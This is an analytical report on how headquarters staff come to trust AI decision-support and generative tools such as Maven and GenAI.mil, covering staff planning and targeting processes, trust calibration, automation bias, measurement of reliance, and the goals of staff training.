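# Trust in AI decision-support tools in military headquarters: governance and staff training

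## AI decision-support tools and the headquarters staff who use them

An AI decision-support tool is software that gives military staff information, predictions, recommendations or draft plans, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces now use these tools in headquarters to merge intelligence feeds into one map, propose targets, match weapons to them, and draft plans and reports. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, whereas a decision-support tool formally leaves the decision to a person. Much therefore depends on whether that person trusts the tool too much, too little or about as much as it deserves. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the University of Southern Denmark, caution against taking the word "support" for granted, since a tool can also weaken its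 user's judgement.

### What a headquarters staff does

A commander cannot read every report that reaches a headquarters or know each unit's fuel state and each road's condition, so armies divide this knowledge among a staff. In a US Army division or corps, the main staff sections are numbered. G-1 handles personnel, G-2 intelligence, G-3 operations and G-4 logistics, and further numbers cover other fields. A chief of staff directs the sections and, according to Boise State University's *Staff Positions* (2014), coordinates them and makes sure they respond promptly. The staff also includes specialists, such as the coordinators for artillery fire and for engineers, and a few people who advise the commander personally. These advisers include the military lawyer, according to ARSOF History, which covers the history of US Army special operations.

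Each section keeps a running estimate, a constantly updated judgement of the situation in its own field and what that means for the operation. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a US defence commentary site, the running estimate is the basic unit of staff work. The essay also reports an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staff show them raw data instead of analysis. Human staff work is therefore an imperfect standard for judging a tool.

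Planning turns a mission into an order. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older manual whose successors keep the same basic process, names seven steps. The headquarters receives a mission, and the staff analyses it, develops several courses of action, which are candidate plans, and tests each by war-gaming it against likely enemy responses. The staff compares the remaining plans, the commander approves one, and the staff writes the orders. The commander also guides the work before approving a plan. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists the commander's guidance and evaluation criteria among the things a staff needs before it can war-game. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that when a staff does not know the steps well, early errors cause more and more trouble as planning goes on.

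*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the targeting cycle as US soldiers practise it: find possible targets, identify and locate them, remove any that are not both lawful and valid, rank the rest, assign them to firing units, and fire. Analysts then assess the damage, after which a target may return to the start of the cycle.

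### What the tools produce, and how they fail

Some tools describe a situation by collecting reports and sensor data, labelling what is in them and showing the result, usually on a map. The best-known example is Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and that computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone pictures with a yellow box. These tools are only as current as the data they receive. A tank company that moved at dawn may still appear in its old position at noon, and its symbol may look no different. The same limit applies to information about a headquarters' own forces. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026),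 US logistics officials were still working in October 2026 towards a single authoritative source of supply data in place of several systems.

Other tools recommend or rank options. Maven can propose which aircraft or battery should strike a given target, and the user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Militaries have had simpler versions for decades. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed using a fixed formula, so the same inputs always give the same answer and anyone can check it. Newer tools derive their rules from large datasets, and a user often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Any tool that learned from data, including the detection models, may perform poorly in conditions the data did not cover. Probasco reports that soldiers in the US 18th Airborne Corps, which refined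 Maven through a series of exercises, noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Most staffs will not have such ready access to developers.

Generative tools use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to draft assessments, summaries, orders and courses of action. Their characteristic failure is fabricating content, which means producing fluent text with no basis in any source. An invented figure for a unit's strength reads exactly like a real one. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes service members using the Pentagon's chatbot portal for memos, slides and award packages while some officials worried about fabrication and bias. The portal's first model tied its answers to Google search results to limit fabrication, but some users feared that those results would contaminate the answers.

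Maven now does all of these things through one interface, which makes it easy for staff to carry trust from one function to another without evidence that the second is reliable. An officer who has found the yellow boxes reliable for a year has learned nothing about the reliability of the text beside them. The model that generates the text may also change. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language functions until at least early 2026, when, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon required its vendors to remove it from their Pentagon work. CSIS could not say which model would replace it. What staff learned about Claude's behavior will be of limited use with a successor.

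### The systems in use

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to label drone footage, and its software platform is now close to standard equipment in US headquarters. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes James Mazol, a Pentagon research official, who said the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, a rise he linked to the war with Iran. In a letter of 9 March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition with its own place in the budget. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, quotes him calling for AI-enabled decision-making as "the cornerstone of our strategy". Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that an agreement of 1 October opened Maven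 to every Marine Corps command and that Marines already file their situation reports through a Maven application.

In the most quoted claim about Maven, Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the US-led war that began in 2003. This is impressive if it holds, but it compares an exercise with a war, and Probasco, who withheld operational details, does not explain how performance was measured. The claim also covers only output and includes no error rate. A cell of 20 has about a hundredth as many people who might notice a mistake. Army leaders also hoped to have firing units make a thousand decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that load evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

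GenAI.mil reaches far more people and mostly supports more routine work. The Pentagon opened this portal to commercial chatbots in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) reported more than 1.6 million users by 26 June 2026. On 31 August, the department announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Gemini (Vincent, 2026). The ChatGPT version handles unclassified documents, including those for planning and logistics.

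Later user counts disagree. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol gave a total in September of 1.7 million users out of 3 million personnel, with about half a million using the portal nearly every day. The next day, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the figure in its title, which came from another senior official. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the portal, so at least one of these figures is out of date or counts something else. None of the counts shows how many users work in a planning or intelligence section. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's launch letter, which told everyone in the department that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". Daily use is easy to order and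 count, but it is harder to tell from usage figures whether people check the output.

Unlike a chatbot, which responds to an officer's questions, Agent Network starts the exchange. The Pentagon unveiled it on 25 June 2026. It uses agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a release from the Department of War (the name the Defense Department took under the Trump administration). The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project. The department says that the network does not select or strike targets by itself and promises rigorous testing, but the release gives no results. Defense One (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance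 of such agents. The design also creates a difficulty because commanders who receive the options do not see the reports that the agents passed over.

Other armed forces are also adopting these tools, though outsiders know less about their systems. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). Israel's Gospel and Lavender are the most discussed targeting tools outside the United States because of their reported use in Gaza. War on the Rocks notes that Chinese procurement documents present AI decision support partly as a remedy for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. Buying a tool for that reason is risky, because weak officers are the least able to catch its mistakes.

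### One plan on its way to the commander

Suppose a corps must stop an enemy force from crossing a river, and its staff uses all these kinds of tools. Several people would handle a proposed course of action in turn.

1. **Detection.** Drone images arrive, and a model labels forty vehicles near a ford. An analyst can confirm, correct or reject each label. Maven makes this quick, which also makes it easy to confirm without really looking.
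2. **The intelligence estimate.** The G-2 section decides what the vehicles mean. They could be the crossing force, a feint or inflatable decoys. An officer can check when the drone took the images and look for a second source, or can pass the count along as it stands.
3. **The draft.** A planner asks a generative tool for courses of action and gets three. A demonstration that Palantir published in 2023 showed a workflow much like this, at that time as an illustration of planned functions. The planner can throw a draft out, rewrite it, or trace its assumptions about bridges and fuel back to the documents.
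4. **The war game.** The staff plays each plan against what the enemy might do. Here the logistics officer may find that the tanks run dry on the second day. It is the most searching check of all, and the most tempting one to shorten when time is short.
5. **The comparison.** The staff scores the plans against the commander's criteria in a table called a decision matrix. If software fills in the scores, someone has to be able to challenge them, and the weights too.
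6. **The decision.** The commander approves a plan, changes it or sends it back. By now it may be a handful of slides, and the forty labels are a long way down.
7. **The order.** A tool may draft this as well, and an officer should compare the draft with what the commander actually decided. Any strike in the plan needs its own approval, which Maven routes up the chain of command.

People can stop a bad plan at seven points, but the person at each point may assume that someone earlier did the checking. Later reviewers also see a more finished product with less of the evidence visible. War on the Rocks makes the related point that reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from building one.

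The same essay describes a 2025 test of the drafting step at Nellis Air Force Base. An AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 per cent of them viable, meaning that they could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their solutions were rated viable. However, the vendor had cleaned and standardised the data beforehand, and the trial lasted only two weeks. Experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the AI system's options unworkable, and one of them called the output an "80 percent solution". The software drafted options quickly and usefully with tidy data, but the test does not show how it would perform with the data a headquarters has during a war.

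At each of those points, a person can err by accepting bad output or discarding good output. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), who did staff work at the Pentagon and the White House, fears that automating such work will lead staff to defer to the machine under stress and also to distrust valid output. Discarding good output tends to leave less of a trace. There will be an inquiry if a corps defends the wrong ford because of an old map, but probably nobody will know if a planner discards a sound draft and the staff's own plan turns out somewhat worse.

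## Trust, reliability and reliance: what a training programme should aim at

A planner who throws away a sound draft and an analyst who confirms forty labels without checking them make opposite mistakes, so telling both to trust their tools more would help only the planner. This report uses four terms to describe what training should change. Trustworthiness is how well a tool performs a given task under given conditions. Trust is a person's attitude, the expectation that the tool will perform the task well. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the tool's actual performance on the task at hand.

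Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can change independently. *Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023), a US Army War College study of the 18th Airborne Corps, gives the example of a model that learned from pictures of tanks in the desert and will probably misjudge a tank partly covered in snow. If snow falls on the river crossing overnight, the detection model becomes less trustworthy, but an analyst who doesn't notice the change trusts it as much as before. Another week, the analyst hears that a neighbouring unit's tool mistook a barn for a missile launcher, and loses trust in a model that has not changed. Then the deadline for the target list moves forward by an hour. The analyst is still doubtful but accepts every label because there is no time to do anything else, so reliance increases without any increase in trust.

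### Matching trust to the tool

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review on which much later work rests, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their model, beliefs about a tool shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, a 2022 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon's test office, Porter and Fealing point out that people may also rely on a tool because they are bored or the task is too strenuous to do alone, even if they trust it little.

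In Lee and See's account, calibration is the match between trust and what the tool can do. Overtrust exceeds the tool's capability, and distrust falls short of it. A match on average is not enough. If a detection model labels vehicles correctly 98 per cent of the time on clear days and 66 per cent of the time in fog, and one day in four is foggy, its overall rate is 90 per cent. An analyst who expects 90 per cent every day is right on average but expects too little on clear days and too much in fog. That analyst's trust lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity, because it doesn't follow changes in capability over time and between situations. An analyst who lowers the expectation only from 98 to 93 per cent in fog has poor resolution, because a large drop in capability produces a small drop in trust. Functional specificity means separate trust for separate functions. An officer who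 trusts the text beside Maven's yellow boxes because the boxes have earned confidence has too little of it.

Lee and See also distinguish three grounds for trusting a machine. Performance is what the tool has done so far, process is how it works and whether that suits the situation, and purpose is what its designers built it for. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. For example, staff who know only the detection model's past record have little basis for judging its output when the enemy starts using decoys.

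Parasuraman and Riley had named the resulting behaviour in 1997. They defined "use" as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which overlaps with what later researchers call automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which overlaps with algorithm aversion, the rejection of an algorithm's advice although it is at least as good as the alternative. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so put the benefits at risk.

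According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly starts with false alarms, often because the designers ignored how rare the target is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 vehicles in an area are missile launchers, and a model flags 95 per cent of launchers but also 5 per cent of everything else. It will raise about 59 flags, fewer than 10 of them on launchers. Staff who start ignoring the flags are right that most are wrong, even though a vendor could truthfully call the model 95 per cent accurate.

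They also describe automation "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The term is useful because it places some of the responsibility above the user. A headquarters might be guilty of abuse if it cut its targeting cell to 20 people before finding out whether 20 people could check the output.

### When checking helps

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is military, and is right 90 per cent of the time, while an officer working alone would be right 75 per cent. In 1,000 outputs the tool gets 900 right and 100 wrong, and the number of correct final answers depends on which outputs the officer overrides.

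| What the officer does | Tool errors corrected (of 100) | Correct outputs overridden (of 900) | Right answers (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Corrects 60% of errors, overrides 5% of correct outputs | 60 | 45 | 915 |
| Corrects 60% of errors, overrides 10% of correct outputs | 60 | 90 | 870 |
| Ignores the tool | 75 | 225 | 750 |

The careful officer lifts the result to 91.5 per cent, slightly better than the tool alone. An officer who catches just as many errors but is a little too ready to object drags it down to 87. (The last row assumes that the officer's mistakes have nothing to do with the tool's.)

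The general condition is short. Let *p* be the share of the tool's outputs that are right, *d* the share of its errors that the officer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the officer wrongly overrides. Officer and tool together are right in *p*(1 − *f*) + *d*(1 − *p*) of cases. Checking helps if this is more than *p*, and subtracting *p* from both sides leaves:

*d*(1 − *p*) > *f* · *p*

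The left side of the condition is the gain from checking and the right side is the loss. For checking to help when a tool is right 90 per cent of the time, the officer must be more than nine times as likely to override an error as to override a correct output. This threshold rises to 99 for a tool that is right 99 per cent of the time and falls to about 2.3 for one that is right 70 per cent of the time. The condition depends on how well the officer can tell the tool's good outputs from its bad ones, not on the officer's accuracy alone. An officer who is less accurate than the tool overall may still be able to do this by using information the model lacks, such as the fact that the pictures are two days old.

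This calculation assumes that every output is clearly right or wrong, that an officer who overrides an error replaces it with the right answer, that checking takes no time, and that all mistakes do equal harm. The second assumption always holds for a yes-or-no question, but not for a location or a fuel estimate. If accepting a wrong output does *k* times as much harm as overriding a correct one, the left side of the condition has to be multiplied by *k*. The officer in the third row, who overrides too readily, then does better than an officer who accepts every output once *k* exceeds 1.5. A headquarters that fears hitting a civilian lorry much more than losing a target may therefore want checks that lower its raw accuracy.

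The weakest assumption is that *d* and *f* stay the same when *p* changes. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the Army War College, Pfaff (2026) cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay less attention to a system that seldom fails. On that view, *d* falls as the tool improves, so people miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

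### Measuring trust and measuring behaviour

Researchers commonly measure trust with questionnaires, though some track brain activity or facial expressions. The most popular questionnaire dates from 2000. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it on 1,485 people who watched and rated both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Its designers meant it to measure one thing, but the answers indicated two, trust and distrust. Someone may score fairly high on both, which a single total would hide. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, note that researchers routinely treat trust as a goal in design and assessment even though it may not predict reliance perfectly.

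The Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, comes from the defence sector. Users rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Four concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern performance, such as "The system performs consistently". Wojton, Porter and colleagues validated the test in 2020 on military-affiliated and civilian samples by showing that its scores predicted scores on related measures. That is a reasonable first step, but it does not show whether the scores predict what people do.

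Porter and Fealing tested this with 294 online participants, who sorted pictures of full cartridges and empty casings either by hand or with a program called Helper. Helper was right 90 per cent of the time for some participants and 60 per cent for others. In the last phase, participants had to choose Helper or hand-sorting for four pictures at a time, with penalties for errors that ranged from 1 to 100 points. The researchers measured how strongly participants turned to hand-sorting as the penalty rose, and found no correlation with TOAST scores (r = −0.03). This evidence is limited because someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would get the same result on that measure, since neither reacted to the penalty. The participants were also not soldiers, and they earned two dollars at most.

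After the first phase, the scores fell among people with the poor Helper and held steady among those with the good one, as they should have. After the last phase, they fell by about the same amount in both groups, although Helper's accuracy had not changed.

Elsewhere, questionnaires do predict reliance to some extent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (r = 0.425) between a trust scale and following AI advice, so the scale accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), ratings mostly tracked reliance too, but participants who rated an unhelpful assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability still followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, found a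 similar pattern among students, who expressed low trust in AI but relied on it heavily. This is a problem for training, because a course could teach staff exactly how a tool fails without much changing their behaviour.

Even a questionnaire that predicted reliance perfectly would not show whether trust was calibrated, because calibration also depends on the tool's performance. A trust score of 6 out of 7 could be right for the detection model on a clear day and far too high for the same model in snow. Staff may also agree that they understand a system's limitations without being able to name them. High trust need not mean carelessness. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53 per cent of the automation's failures, against 19 per cent for low scorers. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent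 AI use, concludes that a trust score alone cannot establish good judgement. It looks instead at whether trust changes with evidence about performance and whether people's actions match the risk of the task.

Observing behaviour avoids the problem of self-report, but simple counts of behaviour have a similar weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance. Many of them counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer after seeing it, but these counts don't show whether the advice was good.

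Suppose the same officer now answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each before seeing the same tool's output. If their errors are independent, the officer and the tool will disagree 300 times, with the tool right in 225 of those cases and the officer right in 75. Two such officers could have the same switching rate, each changing to the tool's answer 200 times, and still get different results. If one switches only when the tool is right, that officer ends up with 950 correct answers. If the other switches in all 75 cases where the tool is wrong and in 125 where it is right, that officer ends up with 800.

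Better measures separate these cases. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The first officer scores 89 per cent for AI reliance and 100 per cent for self-reliance, and the second scores 56 and 0. About half of the reviewed experiments used these measures, but 20 of the 22 tested novices, so they are weak evidence of how an experienced intelligence officer would perform. The measures also require the person to answer before seeing the advice, and in daily work the yellow box is already on the screen when the analyst looks. An exercise can still use them if staff write down their own judgement first and the instructors include outputs they know to be wrong.

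### The case against building trust

Commanders have good reason to ask about trust. Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps in 2020, asked during an exercise, "How do I trust this system?" In *Trusted Partners*, a study from the same Georgetown centre as Probasco's, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found that US defence research had concentrated on building trust into the system through features such as explainability, and had studied the people less. They treat trust as a means to safe and effective use, not as an end in itself. Training should therefore aim at that kind of use, rather than show staff the tool at its best until they feel comfortable with it.

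The arithmetic above supports them. Trust that does not depend on the quality of the output makes an officer accept more of everything, which lowers *f*, as intended, but also lowers *d*. When the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, going from careful checking to accepting everything reduces the officer's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, so a demonstration in good conditions will hardly reveal the loss. If snow or decoys reduce the tool's accuracy to 60 per cent, the careful officer, with *d* and *f* unchanged, is still right 81 per cent of the time, while the one who accepts everything is right only 60 per cent of the time.

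Distrust can also harm people. In the same example, an officer who ignores the good tool loses 15 percentage points, ten times the loss from blind acceptance in good conditions. Pfaff and colleagues argue that faster and more precise fire can reduce the risk to the mission, friendly soldiers and civilians at the same time, and that between two similarly equipped sides, the one that completes its targeting cycle faster wins. If so, leaving a good tool unused also leads to deaths. Their argument rests on how targeting works, not on a count of lives saved, and precision protects civilians only if the staff has identified the target correctly. Still, it is a serious objection to any programme that teaches only suspicion.

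Both arguments fail if the goal is a level of trust, because a programme that always raises trust will harm a staff with a bad tool, and one that always lowers it will harm a staff with a good one. The better goal is a high *d* and a low *f* on the tasks the staff does, in good conditions and bad. Staff who reach that goal may trust the tool either more or less than before.

### Plans, forecasts and the idea of fit

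In the examples so far, someone could find out, at least in principle, whether an output was right. An analyst can send a drone back to see whether the yellow box marks a tank. But the outcome of a course of action doesn't settle whether it was the right choice. If the corps defends the northern ford and the enemy crosses in the south, the plan may still have been the best one available on the evidence. If the enemy comes north, the staff may just have been lucky. Pfaff makes this point using John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can often bring closer, and mysteries, which have none. Testing a model's reliability works for puzzles such as identifying vehicles, but much less well for plans or enemy intentions.

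Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reach a similar view from research on decision-making. They argue that calibrating trust presupposes a known correct answer, a fixed standard of comparison, and settled goals and options. They imagine a hiker whose tool correctly recommends the shorter of two paths. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from a thunderstorm, slips and is injured. The recommendation was accurate, but the shortest path was not what the hiker needed. A planning tool could fail a corps in the same way by finding the fastest road to the ford when the commander needed one hidden from drones. Benk and Sokol add that trusting an adviser is only one way to deal with uncertainty. A corps can also send a patrol, wait for a clearer picture, or keep a reserve that can reach either ford.

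Their argument still allows calibration for some of what a planning tool produces. Plans contain puzzles, such as whether a bridge will carry a tank or whether the fuel will last into the second day. (The evaluators at Nellis judged whether plans were viable, which is a narrower question than whether they were wise.) Forecasts fall in between. If a tool gives an enemy move a 70 per cent chance on a hundred occasions, the move should happen about seventy times, and a staff can check that. However, a staff rarely sees a hundred similar occasions in war, and the enemy reacts. If troops move to the northern ford because of a forecast, the enemy may decide to cross elsewhere, which would make a good forecast look wrong.

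Pfaff proposes asking instead whether staff, tools, data and procedures together fit their operating environment, and he divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is whether the system picks up the relevant information and presents it accurately and intelligibly, without demanding too much effort. Inferential fit is whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the context and can guide action, rather than rely on spurious correlations. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions and whether feedback makes the staff revise its picture. Commanders would assess all three in each decision cycle and watch for signs that the staff's understanding was diverging from events. Staff and tools would not have to succeed every time, only often enough to achieve the goal.

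He is right that testing a model on its own reveals little about the headquarters around it. But he slightly overdraws the contrast between fit and reliability, since *d* and *f* already describe officer and tool together. Unlike reliability, fit comes with no scale or threshold in the commentary, so one commander could call a changed plan a successful adaptation and another could call it proof that the first plan was bad. And when a whole system fits poorly, it may be hard to tell whether to retrain the model or the staff.

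Some parts of fit nevertheless look measurable, although the tests suggested here are not established. To test representation, exercise directors could move an enemy battalion without announcement and record how long the staff's map stays wrong. To test adaptation, they could plant a report that contradicts a plan's main assumption and time how long the staff takes to reopen the plan. Inference is harder to test. Experienced officers could rate the staff's explanations without knowing which came from a tool, but if the raters disagreed widely, their average rating would mean little.

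Lee (2025) describes an early attempt at something similar in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*. The instrument measures "responsivity", which is meant to show test engineers how well an AI system supports people in a particular task, and its questions are specific to that task and machine. In pilot data the scores were higher for a system designed to be more responsive, though some participants appeared to have copied and pasted their answers. Work on whether the scores match people's behaviour was still under way.

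## Over-reliance: following a tool when it is wrong

Automation bias, the habit of following an automated aid instead of weighing the evidence oneself, produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong output, and an omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no alert.

Both errors could happen to the corps at the river. A generative tool drafts a plan that sends tanks over a bridge, and the planner makes a commission error by keeping the route although the engineers' report, open in another window, says the bridge cannot carry them. At the southern ford, a patrol has reported bulldozers cutting a track to the water, but the detection model flags nothing in the images, so the analyst never opens them. An omission error like this is hard to notice because there is nothing on the screen to question.

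The best-known demonstration is a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist instructed pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75 per cent shut it down, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake. Some pilots therefore made this error without automation, but the automated checklist tripled the rate.

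### Complacency and reasonable deference

Complacency is a failure to monitor a system closely enough. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, describes it as detecting fewer of a system's malfunctions than one would when doing the task by hand. A watch officer who stops comparing the automated map with incoming radio reports is complacent, even if no decision depends on the map that night. Automation bias affects the decision itself, as when an officer strikes the target at the top of the list because the software put it there. The two overlap because an officer who has stopped monitoring a tool also tends to accept its recommendations.

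Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, which they admit looks much like complacency, the person never consults the evidence against the tool's answer. In the strong form, the person has seen that evidence and follows the tool anyway. They illustrate the strong form with an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's, which improved the result in 29 cases and made it worse in 38. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

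This difference matters a great deal in a headquarters. A planner who never opened the engineers' report needs a reason to open it. Showing the report again to a planner who has already read it will achieve little, because that planner's mistake is giving the tool's answer too much weight.

Following a tool that turns out to be wrong is not always bias. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something they cannot check in a reasonable time. They count an error as automation bias only if someone with the expertise the job requires could have recognised the contrary evidence with proper effort. The bridge example clearly meets this test. But if an officer has 72 seconds for a decision and would need ten minutes to find the contrary report, the fault lies with whoever set the workload, and teaching the officer about bias will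 not fix the lack of time.

Institutions can also push people to defer to a tool. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment software was particularly reliable, yet preferred to use it because it lowered their professional risk. A headquarters could create the same incentive by asking for a written justification when an officer overrides the tool but not when the officer accepts its output. An instructor who saw only the acceptances might conclude that the staff trusted the tool too much, when in fact they were protecting themselves.

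The boundary between strong bias and sensible deference is less firm than Jovchevski and colleagues suggest. They argue that a person's confidence in their own answer does not determine whether their trust was calibrated, and judge calibration by whether the resulting decisions were right. Yet an expert who is unsure, and who knows that the software usually does better on such images, may be following a good rule by deferring, even when it fails in a particular case. If switching had helped the pathologists 38 times and hurt them 29 times, the habit would have been worth keeping despite the 29 errors. Judging the habit over many cases is fairer than calling each bad outcome biased.

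### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias mainly through attention. An operator usually has several tasks at once, and the task the machine is already doing competes for attention with tasks that nobody else will do. An analyst with forty vehicle labels to confirm also has a ringing telephone to answer and a briefing to finish. The labels have been fine all week, so the analyst only glances at them. If nothing goes wrong, or nobody notices that it has, the analyst learns that a glance is enough and checks the labels even less carefully the next week. This can happen to a conscientious person who is putting effort where it seems to be needed.

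A person may also open the right report and still miss the line that contradicts the tool. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who make commission errors give the contrary information too little weight or fail to process it at all. Software that logs which documents an officer opened would not show which of the two had happened.

Experience gives little protection against over-reliance. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simply spending more time practising a task does not overcome complacency. In later work, wrong advice from software made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow it. By contrast, a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots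 were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones. A headquarters therefore cannot assume that senior officers will catch errors that junior officers miss.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis. If so, a tool that recommends which battery should fire carries more risk of bias than one that only marks vehicles on a map, even if both are equally accurate.

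Divided attention cannot be the whole explanation. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of studies from health care and human factors research, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in people who had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and were difficult to verify. Lyell and Coiera connect the bias with cognitive load, the mental effort a decision requires. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture beneath it, but a planner checking a course of action has to go through the bridges, the fuel, the timings and the assumptions about the enemy, which may take nearly as long as writing the plan. If Lyell and Coiera are right, removing distractions would help that planner less than one might hope.

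Their later experiment casts some doubt on this explanation. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system, sometimes with alerts that were wrong or missing. The students missed prescribing errors that the software failed to flag and acted on clinically incorrect alerts. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions changed the rate of these errors. Load may matter less than the review suggests, or the harder scenarios may not have been hard enough to show its effect.

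The students also made far fewer prescribing errors when the alerts were correct. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review focused on health care, likewise found that most research showed better performance with decision support, though studies often overlooked the new errors it introduced. Switching the tool off to avoid those new errors would also bring back the errors it prevents.

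Most of these studies concern older alerts and classifiers, but there is some evidence on language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when they used a leading model that was sometimes wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less taxing, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. A planner may sincerely report that a chatbot made an estimate easier to write and left them more confident in it, but that is not evidence that the estimate is better.

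### The trouble with a good record

Lyell and Coiera report that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Users who see an aid make mistakes have a reason to keep checking it, which fits the argument by Zerilli and colleagues that people pay less attention to a system that seldom fails.

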